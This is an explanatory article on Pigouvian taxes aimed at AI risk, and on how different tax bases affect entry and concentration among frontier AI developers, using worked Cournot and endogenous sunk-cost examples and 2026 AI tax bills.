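# Corrective taxes on AI risk, barriers to entry, and whether fewer AI developers would be safer

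## What is a corrective tax on AI risk, and how could it keep competitors out?

A corrective tax makes a firm pay for harm or risk it imposes on others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. A corrective tax on AI risk would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It would charge them for the chance that their models seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk.

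Such a tax could also change who builds AI. If it costs newcomers more than it costs established companies, some newcomers will stay away, and the established companies will have fewer rivals. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether this would make AI more or less dangerous.

### External costs and the taxes that correct them

An external cost is a cost of an activity that falls on outsiders who aren't compensated for it, so the product's price leaves it out. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Mellon University survey of the options, Faivre and Cen (2026) trace the idea to Pigou, whose examples included industrial smoke.

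Suppose a factory makes a $50 profit on each tonne it produces, while the smoke does $60 of damage to the neighbours. Together, the factory and its neighbours lose $10 a tonne, but the factory keeps producing because it doesn't pay for the damage. A tax equal to the damage corrects this by making production unprofitable. Now suppose a filter costs $20 a tonne and cuts the damage to $10. The factory would buy the filter without being ordered to, because it would still keep $20 a tonne after paying for the filter and $10 in tax.

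The result depends on taxing the smoke rather than the output. A $60 tax on every tonne of output, whether or not making it produced smoke, would have closed the factory and given it no reason to pay for cleaner production.

The factory might also raise its price and pass part of the tax on to customers. Economists call the share of a tax that shows up in the price its pass-through, and they call who bears the tax in the end its incidence. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can still work with pass-through, because customers buy less of the harmful product when its price rises. But someone other than the company named in the law may end up poorer.

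### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to price

AI's external costs, according to Faivre and Cen, include catastrophic risks such as people losing control of an AI system or someone using one to make a biological weapon. The reasoning is the same as for smoke. A developer collects the gains from a more powerful model, while the risk spreads across all of society and on to future generations, so the developer leaves that risk out when deciding how far to scale a model and when to release it. Bankruptcy also limits what any company can lose, however much damage it does.

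They also count fear, and whatever people spend in response to it, as a second cost, which society bears even if no catastrophe happens. This is a weaker reason for a tax. They note that developers often gain from claiming that their models are more powerful than others, which feeds the fear, so a tax based on public fear would partly be a tax on advertising.

The rate of a corrective tax should match the marginal external cost, which is the extra damage from one more unit of the taxed activity. An inspector can measure a factory's smoke, but for a rare disaster the tax has to be based on expected damage, the probability multiplied by the loss. For a training run that might cause $10 trillion of harm, the right tax is $10 million if the probability is one in a million, and $1 billion if it is one in ten thousand. Both probabilities are invented, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes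 to help choose between them. Faivre and Cen call the quantities involved "inherently speculative". A rate that is too low leaves the danger in place, and one that is too high stops useful work, probably starting at the companies with the least money.

They also argue that when producing something causes irreversible harm, the tax should be applied close to production. For frontier AI, that suggests taxing training rather than sales.

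### How a tax becomes a barrier to entry

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, because the computing bill is the same whether the model later serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. Most of that cost is also sunk, meaning that the developer cannot recover it if it leaves the market. It can sell its chips, but it gets little for a model that nobody wants. Answering customers' queries is a per-unit cost, which the developer incurs again with each sale.

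Companies already in a market are incumbents, and those trying to join it are entrants. An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that entrants face but incumbents either never faced or no longer face. The second kind matters most for AI, because incumbents have already paid for the models they sell.

Suppose an entrant must spend $1 billion to train a competitive model and expects to earn $1.2 billion from it after running costs, so it plans to go ahead. Then the government introduces a training levy, a 30 percent tax on the computing used to train a model. The entrant's outlay rises to $1.3 billion, it expects to lose $100 million, and it stays out. An incumbent that finished an equally good model the year before owes nothing on it and now has one fewer rival. It will pay the levy on its next model, but it can use earnings from the old one to do so. The strength of this effect depends heavily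 on what is taxed.

Faivre and Cen argue that taxation has an advantage for small firms because AI-specific rules often require a compliance team, whereas every firm already files taxes and can hire an accountant. This is true of the paperwork but not of the $300 million. They also warn that lobbying could result in an AI tax that protects incumbents and shifts its cost to smaller companies.

Fewer rivals can give the remaining companies market power, the ability to hold prices above the level that competition would allow. Economists look for market power by measuring concentration, which is how much of a market a few firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the merger guidelines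 that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The index misses some safety risks because it counts only sales. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model but sells nothing adds zero to it. For some questions about risk, the number of companies able to train frontier models matters more than their market shares.

The argument about corrective taxes and competition therefore depends on whether the tax reduces the number of developers and, separately, whether a smaller number is safer. Driving entrants away might calm a race in which each company cuts corners to stay ahead, so that customers would pay more but everyone would be safer. It might also leave two or three companies with no competitor able to expose their mistakes, and the public would then face both higher prices and greater risk. Whatever happens to the number of developers,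 the tax could also lead each of them to train less, or train more carefully. That gain could outweigh a loss from weaker competition or add to the benefit of a slower race.

### What was on the table in 2026

Three U.S. House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) on August 6, 2026. Its official purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge by the token.

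A company would owe either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. For example, a developer that processes $1.2 billion worth of tokens but gives half of them away and takes in $600 million would owe $24 million under the token measure, because the sales measure yields only $18 million. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double measure would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

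Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, as measured by U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work. They increase as unemployment rises above that level. The tax covers those who develop, modify or sell access to qualifying foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and it excludes some research and nonprofit uses. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that deploys the model pays if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The tax's stated purpose is employment. All the revenue goes to the new agency and its grants for jobs in fields such as housing, child care and infrastructure, and the sponsors also hope the tax will offset the tax saving a company makes when it automates a job.

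Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had taken a different approach. His bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make companies pay the tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of each company's equity. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Sanders called this a one-time tax, but under the bill, if the company later issued 10 million shares to investors or employees, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more.

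The Sanders bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI services. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the bill names no taxpayers and applies much more broadly. It defines "AI services" as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve. Covered companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other business.

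The bill's effect on entry is hard to predict. A young company past the $200 million mark that raises money by selling shares would have to match every sale with a gift to the Treasury, while a rival that could pay for training out of revenue would seldom need to. But the forced separation would cut some large incumbents off from the advertising or software profits that now pay for their training.

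The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource, built from humanity's writing, art and code, whose wealth the public should share. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose legal scholarship supplied the idea for the tax, say in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it aims to raise revenue, redistribute wealth and give the public a voice in company decisions. The bill addresses safety through that public voice. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards, and public safety is among the goals it must promote. A representative could argue against a reckless training run, but the tax itself would take half of a company's shares whether the company was reckless or careful.

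H.R. 10044 ties its tax rate to unemployment and S. 4825 sets a fixed rate, so neither tax depends on the risk of training a dangerous model.

None of the 34 options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is presented as a tax on the danger of training. The paper lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. Its aims include revenue, a fair contribution from AI companies, fewer layoffs, less speculative investment and a check on concentrated power. Several items, such as a cloud computing tax or a chip tariff, would still make training more expensive. A House bill described in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* is not presented as a tax on that danger either. It would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. Training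 uses a great deal of electricity, so the charge would apply to it, but at the same rate as to any other computing.

Faivre and Cen directly address the risks of large models and suggest a tax on excess or windfall profits. They concede that this tax would not price any particular harm at the margin. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable, so a profits tax would have collected nothing from three of the companies that train the most capable models. Faivre and Cen also consider charging developers whose models exceed a certain size, but expect companies to restructure to avoid the cutoff.

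A tax on training computing would be the closest thing to a corrective tax on AI risk. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, object that it discourages the training that makes models better, and that its revenue shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Someone worried about the danger of more capable models would want the tax because it discourages that training. But it would still tax computing rather than risk, so two developers who used the same amount of computing would pay the same, however much each had spent on safety.

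## Does it matter what the tax is charged on?

A tax's base is what it is charged on. A tax on AI developers could be a flat fee per developer, or it could be charged on the computing used for training, each unit of service, revenue or profit. Two taxes that raise the same amount from an established company can affect a newcomer very differently, because taxes fall due at different times and only some grow with sales.

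### Five bases compared

A flat fee charges every developer the same amount, for example $50 million a year for a licence and a safety audit. A company usually owes it before it has any customers, and can avoid it only by not becoming a developer. Faivre and Cen say a corrective tax should be charged on something the taxpayer can still reduce, because otherwise it can't change behaviour at the margin. A flat fee could therefore affect whether a company trains frontier models, but not how large or how risky those models are.

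A levy on training computing is a variable cost while a developer is planning a training run and a fixed cost once the run is over. A 30 percent levy on a planned $1 billion run gives the developer a reason to make it smaller, because cutting the run by a tenth saves $30 million in tax. After the full run, the developer has paid $300 million regardless of how many customers it gets, which works out to $300 per customer with a million customers and $3 with a hundred million.

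*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on incentives for efficient AI, mentions a broader tax on all the computing operations a company uses. This tax would apply to both training and answering queries, so the part charged on queries would grow with sales.

A use tax is charged when a customer buys something. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, such as 10 cents on $1 of tokens, with an exemption for companies below a revenue threshold. They rate a use tax as a low risk to innovation and a tax on computing operations as a high one, but these ratings are judgements, and they recommend that economists model the effects. A use tax is weak as a safety measure because, as Faivre and Cen point out, it misses training, so a laboratory that trained a dangerous model would owe no tax if it sold nothing.

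A revenue tax also grows with sales, but it depends on price as well as quantity. The surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose is close to a revenue tax because it is a percentage of the bill. A company owes a revenue tax even when it is losing money, but it owes a profit tax only when its income exceeds its costs.

| Base | Does the bill grow with sales? | When does it fall due? | How can a developer reduce it? |
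|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No | Usually before the first sale | Only by staying out |
| Training levy | No | During training, before the first sale | By training with less computing |
| Use tax | Yes, with units sold | At each sale | By selling fewer units |
| Revenue tax | Yes, with money received | As revenue comes in | By selling less or charging less |
| Profit tax | Only if profit grows | After the company makes a profit | By earning less or deducting more |

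### How each tax changes the number of firms

In a standard model of competition, a tax on sales can also keep competitors out, although a reader of the table might conclude that only the flat fee and the training levy do.

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total output, Q. Suppose the price is a − Q, so that each extra unit lowers it by 1. Each firm pays a running cost of c and a tax of t per unit, plus a fixed cost of K to be in the market.

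A firm that sells q units gains its margin, a − Q − c − t, by selling one more. It also loses about q, because the price of everything else it sells falls by 1. It therefore expands until the margin equals q. If N identical firms do this, Q is Nq, and each firm produces

q = (a − c − t)/(N + 1).

Since the margin is also q, each firm earns q² before paying its fixed cost. New firms enter as long as q² is at least K, and entry stops when q = √K. Putting this into the equation above gives the number of firms:

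N = (a − c − t)/√K − 1.

If a − c = 100 and K = 400, then without a tax N = 100/20 − 1 = 4. Each firm produces 20 units, and total output is 80.

A flat fee of 225 raises the fixed cost to 625, whose square root is 25, so N = 100/25 − 1 = 3. The three remaining firms produce 25 units each, or 75 in total. A training levy of 56.25 percent would have the same effect, because it would add 225 to a training bill of 400.

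A tax of 20 per unit doesn't change the fixed cost, but it also reduces the number of firms to three, since N = 80/20 − 1 = 3. If all four firms stayed, each would produce 16 units and earn 256, which doesn't cover its fixed cost of 400. One leaves, and the other three produce 20 units each, or 60 in total. The tax lowers the profits available in the market, so they cover the cost of fewer training runs.

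A revenue tax is easiest to add if the running cost is zero, so that a = 100. With three firms, each sells 25 units at a price of 25 and takes in 625. A 36 percent tax takes 225 of that and leaves 400, just enough to cover the fixed cost. In this special case, the revenue tax has the same effect as the flat fee.

| | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price above running cost | Tax collected |
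|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Flat fee of 225 | 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 675 |
| Tax of 20 per unit | 3 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Revenue tax of 36 percent, no running cost | 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 675 |

The flat fee and the unit tax each remove one competitor, but the unit tax cuts output by a quarter and the flat fee by only a sixteenth. The unit tax raises the price by 20, so customers pay all of it. For each competitor lost, the unit tax does more for someone who wants less AI use, though the two are equal for someone worried about the number of training runs.

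INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, the announcement of an October 2026 talk by Irwin, presents token taxes, a form of use tax, as a remedy for the inequality and concentration that could follow if AI erodes government revenue. A token tax might well give governments more money and more power relative to AI companies, but in the Cournot example a tax on every unit sold makes the market itself more concentrated. An exemption for small sellers could change that.

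The example gives whole-number answers only because of its inputs. In a real market, a small tax may not remove any firms. If a − c were 112, the market would still have room for only four firms, and all four would stay under a unit tax of 10. The model also fixes the cost of training at K, although developers actually choose how much to spend on a better model.

### What favours established companies

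A tax can reduce the number of firms without protecting incumbents. The model treats all four firms alike and doesn't determine which one leaves. To see which taxes help incumbents, suppose three companies have already trained their AI models and a newcomer is deciding whether to become the fourth.

Without a tax, the newcomer would earn 400 from customers, just enough to cover its training. A unit tax of 20 would cut that to 256, so the newcomer stays out. The three incumbents then earn 400 each after tax, so they are no better off than they would have been with a fourth competitor and no tax.

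A levy of 225 on new training also keeps the newcomer out, but it leaves each incumbent earning 625 instead of 400. The incumbents pay nothing because they finished training before the levy began. They keep the extra 225 until they need new models and owe the levy themselves, unless the law exempts them. If they had to pay the levy too, they would be back at 400.

A fixed charge entrenches incumbents when only newcomers pay it. It can also do so when everyone pays it, if newcomers find it harder to raise the money. Suppose two companies each pay a $300 million training levy two years before their new models earn anything. One pays out of earnings that would otherwise have returned 8 percent a year, so after two years the levy has cost it about $350 million. The other must raise the money from investors who expect 25 percent a year from a risky new company, so its cost is about $469 million.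 Investors may also limit how much they will risk on an untested company. If that limit is $1.2 billion, a project that needs $1.3 billion including the levy can't go ahead, however good its prospects.

This advantage is smaller than it looks for some incumbents. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable. These companies would therefore also have to ask investors for money to pay a levy, though they could show those investors an existing product and customers. Some newcomers are divisions of rich companies and don't need outside money.

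A use tax largely avoids the timing problem, because a company with no sales owes nothing. But investors will still count the expected tax on future sales when deciding whether to fund training, which is why the use tax reduced entry in the model. A revenue tax is somewhat harder on a young company. If the rate were 3 percent, a company with $100 million in sales and $400 million in costs would owe $3 million on top of its $300 million loss.

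A profit tax seems to burden newcomers least, and in theory it can be neutral. Economists distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to fund a project, from rents, which are anything above that. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on rents alone wouldn't discourage any investment. A tax on cash flow can come close to this if companies deduct their investments immediately and the government treats losses the same way as gains, but Korinek and Lockwood note that treating losses this way is difficult in practice.

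Treating losses differently can turn a profit tax into an entry barrier. Suppose training costs $1 billion and has a 50 percent chance of producing a model that earns $2.4 billion after running costs. If it fails, it earns nothing. The expected profit is $200 million. Now add a 30 percent profit tax:

- If the government refunds 30 percent of any loss, a success is worth $980 million after tax and a failure costs $700 million. The expected profit is $140 million, and the project goes ahead.
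- If there is no refund, a success is still worth $980 million, but a failure costs the full $1 billion. The project now has an expected loss of $10 million.

An incumbent with other profits doesn't need a refund, because it can subtract a failed project's loss from those profits and save $300 million in tax. The project is therefore still worth $140 million to the incumbent. A newcomer with no other income faces the $10 million expected loss and stays out. Letting companies carry losses forward to later years helps only those that survive long enough to make a profit.

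Korinek and Lockwood add that high profits can be a reward for taking risk rather than a rent. A government that looks only at the winners of a risky race will see their enormous profits but not the losses of the firms that failed. If it taxes those profits heavily as a windfall, it may be taxing the return that persuaded investors to back any of the competitors.

### Can a per-unit tax produce the right number of firms?

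If a corrective tax leaves fewer firms, that may be because there were too many before. Economists define the right number as the one that gives society the greatest benefit after subtracting production costs and harm to outsiders. In the 1980s, they disagreed about whether a tax on each unit could produce that number.

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, concluded that a tax on output alone cannot, in general, bring about the efficient outcome in the long run. Their example was a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. If starting a furnace does $100 of damage and each tonne of steel does another $1, four mills that make 100 tonnes each do $800 of damage in total, while one mill that makes 400 tonnes does $500.

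A tax of $1 a tonne matches the damage from each extra tonne, but it doesn't charge for the damage from start-ups. It also doesn't encourage mills to grow, because it adds the same $1 to the cost of a tonne at every level of production. The output at which a mill's cost per tonne is lowest therefore doesn't change. In the long run, competition keeps mills at that size, and the tax changes only how many there are. Carlton and Loury say the government is trying to control two quantities, the number of firms and their size, with one instrument.

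They solved this by adding a second instrument, a lump sum for each firm. In the steel example, this would be a charge of $100 per mill. In general, the lump sum is a tax when damage per unit falls as a firm grows, and a subsidy when damage per unit rises. They identified one exception, where a tax per unit is enough because damage depends only on the industry's total output, however many firms produce it.

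If much of the risk arises during training, or once a model exists and someone could steal it, that risk doesn't depend on the number of customers. A use tax alone would then charge each developer too little, and the correct tax would include a fixed charge per developer or per training run, even though that charge would reduce entry. If most of the harm comes from everyday use, such as fraud that grows with the number of queries, a use tax would be enough. Both kinds of risk exist, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of either.

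Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, argued that the problem Carlton and Loury found came from taxing steel instead of smoke. If each mill pays for all its smoke at a rate that reflects the harm, its bill includes the start-up smoke. A mill that makes 100 tonnes then pays $200, equal to the damage it does, and no separate fee is needed. A tax on steel with a lump sum added would correct the number and size of the mills but, like any tax on output, wouldn't reward them for installing filters.

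Spulber's solution is hard to apply to AI because nobody can measure the risk directly. A tax on the computing used for training is a tax on an input, like a tax on the coal a mill burns. Spulber found that policies aimed at particular inputs do worse than charging for emissions directly, because a firm can often cut its emissions in other ways. An AI developer, for example, can also reduce risk through better security and more careful testing.

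Spulber also considered setting the same emissions limit for every firm. In the model, this attracted too many firms and led to too much pollution, because firms paid nothing for emissions below the limit. A charge on emissions can therefore leave fewer firms than a uniform limit would and still be the better policy.

Both papers assume many small, competing firms, which describes frontier AI poorly. With large firms, even a tax on emissions can discourage entry too much. Collinge and Oates showed why in an earlier article. Suppose the harm from each extra unit of pollution rises evenly from nothing to $10 as a firm emits its ten units. The total harm is $50, but a tax of $10 a unit comes to $100. If the firm's product is worth $80 more than it costs to make, society gains $30 by keeping the firm, yet the tax drives it out. If each extra unit does less harm than the last, the tax is too low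 and too many firms may enter. Nobody has measured which of these is true for AI.

### The objection to taxing computing

Some economists think computing is a bad thing to tax, however low the rate. Brian Albrecht makes this argument in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), starting from a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. The result is that governments should avoid taxing intermediate goods, the things businesses buy to make other things, and should tax what people consume instead, so that businesses can produce as efficiently as possible. Computing is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it makes all of these more expensive.

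Data centres are also capital, and a tax on them discourages investment that would make AI cheaper. Albrecht expects much of the burden to fall on workers through lower wages, because capital can move elsewhere. If only the United States taxed computing, training could move to Canada or the Gulf states. Lawmakers would also have trouble deciding which computing to tax, since the same chip can train a language model or render a video game.

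Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a tax on computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They accept token taxes only on sales to final consumers, with sales to businesses exempt. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) An exemption that broad would reduce a use tax's effect on entry, particularly for newcomers that sell mainly to other companies. The tax would also not cover any risk from AI that businesses use.

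The objection is strong against a tax meant to raise money but much weaker against a corrective tax. Steel is also an intermediate good, for example, and that is no reason to leave a steel mill's smoke untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood state in their longer paper that they study taxes only as a source of revenue and leave out external harms, including existential risks. They also list taxing negative externalities among the accepted lessons of tax theory.

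Albrecht does consider external effects, and suggests that the correct tax might be below zero, meaning a subsidy. Companies that build and use computing may teach others how to do it more cheaply, or make possible inventions that they don't profit from. But Albrecht distrusts arguments from external effects, whether they are about AI's benefits or its dangers, and so doesn't recommend a subsidy. The article also doesn't estimate the size of the external benefits, so it can't show that they outweigh the risks.

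The remaining part of the objection is that most computing harms nobody, so a tax on all of it would charge a weather forecast at the same rate as a frontier training run. A levy on only the largest training runs would mostly avoid this, but it would still raise costs for businesses that use the resulting models. It would also need a definition of training. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on every form of training would fall on companies that adapt other developers' models for their own products, and could push them to use those models unchanged. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one, so such a broad levy would also tax one of the cheapest ways into the industry.

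## Would only a few firms build frontier AI even without a tax?

In the Cournot example, the cost of training was fixed at 400 per firm, and no firm could win customers by spending more. Real developers can, because a larger training run usually produces a better model. When firms compete by spending more, a market may have room for only a few of them, however large the market grows. Economists call this a natural oligopoly. If frontier AI is a natural oligopoly, the market would be concentrated even without a tax, and a tax on training might not make it more concentrated.

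### Entry costs that firms choose

In *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991), John Sutton distinguished between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. Technology or law determines an exogenous sunk cost, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019), a handbook chapter, gives a licence fee as another example. Firms choose the size of an endogenous sunk cost, such as spending on advertising or research, in order to compete. The cost of training a frontier model is largely endogenous.

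If the entry cost is exogenous, a bigger market supports more firms. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the rule for a Cournot market in which customers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. If each firm pays σ to enter, the market supports √(S/σ) firms. With σ = 4, that is five firms when S = 100 and ten when S = 400.

If the cost of competing is endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, they spend more in a bigger market because winning customers' loyalty is worth more in total. The cost of competing therefore grows with the market, leaving no more room for new firms than before.

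Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, the four largest firms could hold less than 5 percent of a market that was large relative to its set-up costs, but in industries that advertised heavily, the four largest never held less than 25 percent.

### How many firms fit

A simple version of the model gives an exact number of firms. Customers spend S in total, and each buys whichever product offers the most quality for its price. A firm that wants quality u must spend F = F₀u^β on training, so improving quality by 1 percent raises the training cost by about β percent. After training, the firms compete as in the Cournot example.

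1. With N identical firms, each takes in S/N. Cournot competition brings the price to the point where 1/N of that revenue is left after running costs, so each firm earns S/N² before paying for training.

2. Suppose one firm makes its model slightly better than the others. It takes customers from all of its rivals, and its earnings rise by 2(N − 1)²/N percent for each 1 percent of extra quality. That is about 2.7 percent with three firms and 4.5 percent with four.

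3. A firm keeps improving its model until the extra earnings only just cover the extra training. This happens when 2(N − 1)²/N × S/N² = βF.

4. New firms enter until earnings only just cover training, so that F = S/N². Putting this into the equation in step 3 cancels both F and S, and leaves 2(N − 1)²/N = β, or

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

The number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market or on F₀. If the market doubles, each firm spends twice as much on training.

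| β | Cost of doubling quality | Number of firms | Share of revenue spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 | 38 percent |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 | 27 percent |
| 6 | 64 times as much | 4.8 | 21 percent |

The faster costs rise with quality, the more firms the market can support, because each firm gains less by outspending the others. These numbers are also maximums, so a real market can have fewer firms. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, a review of research on competition and innovation, describes Sutton's later result for research spending as a lower bound on concentration.

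### What a tax does to that number

A 30 percent training levy raises the cost of quality from F₀u^β to 1.3F₀u^β. Since F₀ cancels out of the equation for N, the levy doesn't change the number of firms.

The levy does reduce training. If S = 100 and β = 4, each of the 3.7 firms spends 7.2 on training without a tax. With the levy, each still pays 7.2 in total, but 5.5 goes to training and 1.7 to the government. Quality falls by about 6 percent. No firm loses customers, because its rivals' models get worse by the same amount.

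A flat fee works differently because it doesn't depend on how much a firm trains. After paying a fee of f, a firm has S/N² − f left for training, so the condition becomes

2(N − 1)²/N = β(1 − fN²/S).

With the same S and β, a fee of 3 reduces the number of firms from about 3.7 to about 3.1.

| | Firms | Training per firm | Total training | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3.7 | 7.2 | 26.8 | 0 |
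| Training levy of 30 percent | 3.7 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| Flat fee of 3 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 23.0 | 9.3 |

The levy is better than the fee for someone worried about how capable the most advanced models are. The levy makes every model smaller without removing any competitors, while the fee reduces competition and leads each remaining firm to train slightly more. The fee's effect shrinks as the market grows. If S were 10,000 instead of 100, the same fee would lower N only from 3.73 to 3.72.

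Because the number of firms must be whole, the market with β = 4 holds three, each of which earns 11.1, spends 7.4 on training and keeps a profit of 3.7. The fee of 3 would take most of that profit without driving any firm out, but a fee of 4 would leave room for only two firms. The levy would leave each firm's profit unchanged, because each would still pay out 7.4. Customers would bear the cost by getting a worse product.

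Ford and Stern's work suggests that this loss to customers is real. They simulated a growing market in which competition over quality gradually reduces the number of firms, and measured customers' welfare as quality divided by price. Customers still became better off, because quality rose faster than prices. The calculation leaves out any danger from the better product, and that danger is the reason for a corrective tax on AI.

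A use tax of 20 per unit removed one of the four firms in the earlier Cournot example, but it removes none in this model, because customers spend the same total at any price. They buy less, but each firm still earns S/N². A 20 percent revenue tax has the same effect as a market 20 percent smaller, so it reduces training but not the number of firms. The two models give different results only because they make different assumptions about demand, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the market for AI.

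### Which assumptions fail in AI

The derivation assumes that firms are identical, choose their quality at the same time, can borrow whatever they need, and all pay the tax. None of this is true of AI. Google designs its own chips and pays for training out of advertising profits, while its younger rivals depend on what investors will risk. Companies release models at different times, so a newcomer has to compete with existing models.

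These differences affect how many firms survive, but most of them don't make the tax less neutral. If all developers pay the same percentage on every model, and customers care only about which model is better, they all cut training by the same factor, so a poorly funded company falls no further behind.

In the previous section's example, a newcomer could raise $1.2 billion, and a competitive model cost $1 billion to train with or without the tax. A 30 percent levy kept the newcomer out by raising the total to $1.3 billion. If the levy had led its rivals to train smaller models too, the newcomer could have matched them by spending about $770 million on training and $230 million on the levy, the same $1 billion total as without the tax.

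Exempting some rivals undoes the result. Suppose the three firms each spend 7.4 on training and keep 3.7 as profit, but only one owes the tax. If it matched the other two firms' training spending, it would owe 2.2 at a rate of 30 percent and its whole profit at 50 percent. It could reduce its tax bill by training less, but then it would lose customers to the exempt firms. Rivals might be exempt because they trained their models before the tax began or because they train them in another country.

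The levy would also have to cover everything firms spend on quality. A tax on computing leaves out salaries and data, so it would favour developers that can improve a model with good researchers instead of more chips. If worse models led customers to spend less on AI, set-up costs that don't depend on quality would take up a larger share of the industry's revenue, and the market would support fewer firms.

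Finally, the model assumes that all customers agree about which product is better. Drug companies spend heavily on research, yet many survive, partly because a better cancer drug doesn't take patients away from a heart drug. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), a review of Sutton's later book on research-intensive industries, found that neat theories were hard to match with the "messy empirical evidence" from those industries. AI might come to resemble the drug industry if separate companies led in coding, medicine and video, but less so if one general model were the best at everything.

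### Are training costs high enough to keep the market small?

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI faces strong pressure towards concentration and that the market may tip, meaning that one or a few companies pull ahead and the rest give up. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

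The two positions are closer than they sound. A market with room for four firms is not a natural monopoly, and Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four companies work at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition in late 2024, with prices that barely covered running costs. Their disagreement is over whether that competition will last.

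Korinek and Vipra begin their case with economies of scale, since a bigger company spreads the cost of training over more customers. They also point to economies of scope, since the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. If the market stayed the same size, rising costs would mean it could support fewer and fewer companies. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether required investment or expected profits will grow faster. In Sutton's model the two grow together because firms spend more when they expect to earn more, so the number of companies would stay small but stable.

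Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost matters only relative to demand. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. They argue that a training cost of that size does not keep any firm out of the market.

These figures leave about $7 billion unspent, but Goldstein and Salib also say that frontier companies were losing a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to research, development and growth. In Sutton's framework, most of that spending belongs in F, because firms choose it to win customers. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training costs usually count only the final run, not the trial runs before it.

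The estimate depends heavily on which spending is counted. In the model, once entry has removed all profit, each of N firms spends 1/N of its revenue on quality. Counting only a $1 billion training run would imply about thirteen firms. Counting the more than $8 billion that a loss-making company must have spent beyond its running costs would imply fewer than two. That is surely too low, since much of the money was meant to earn revenue in later years, but the estimate based on $1 billion is no more reliable.

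### Can imitators keep the market open?

Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that matching the world's best model six months later costs far less than training it in the first place. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today could be matched for $125 million in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's methods.

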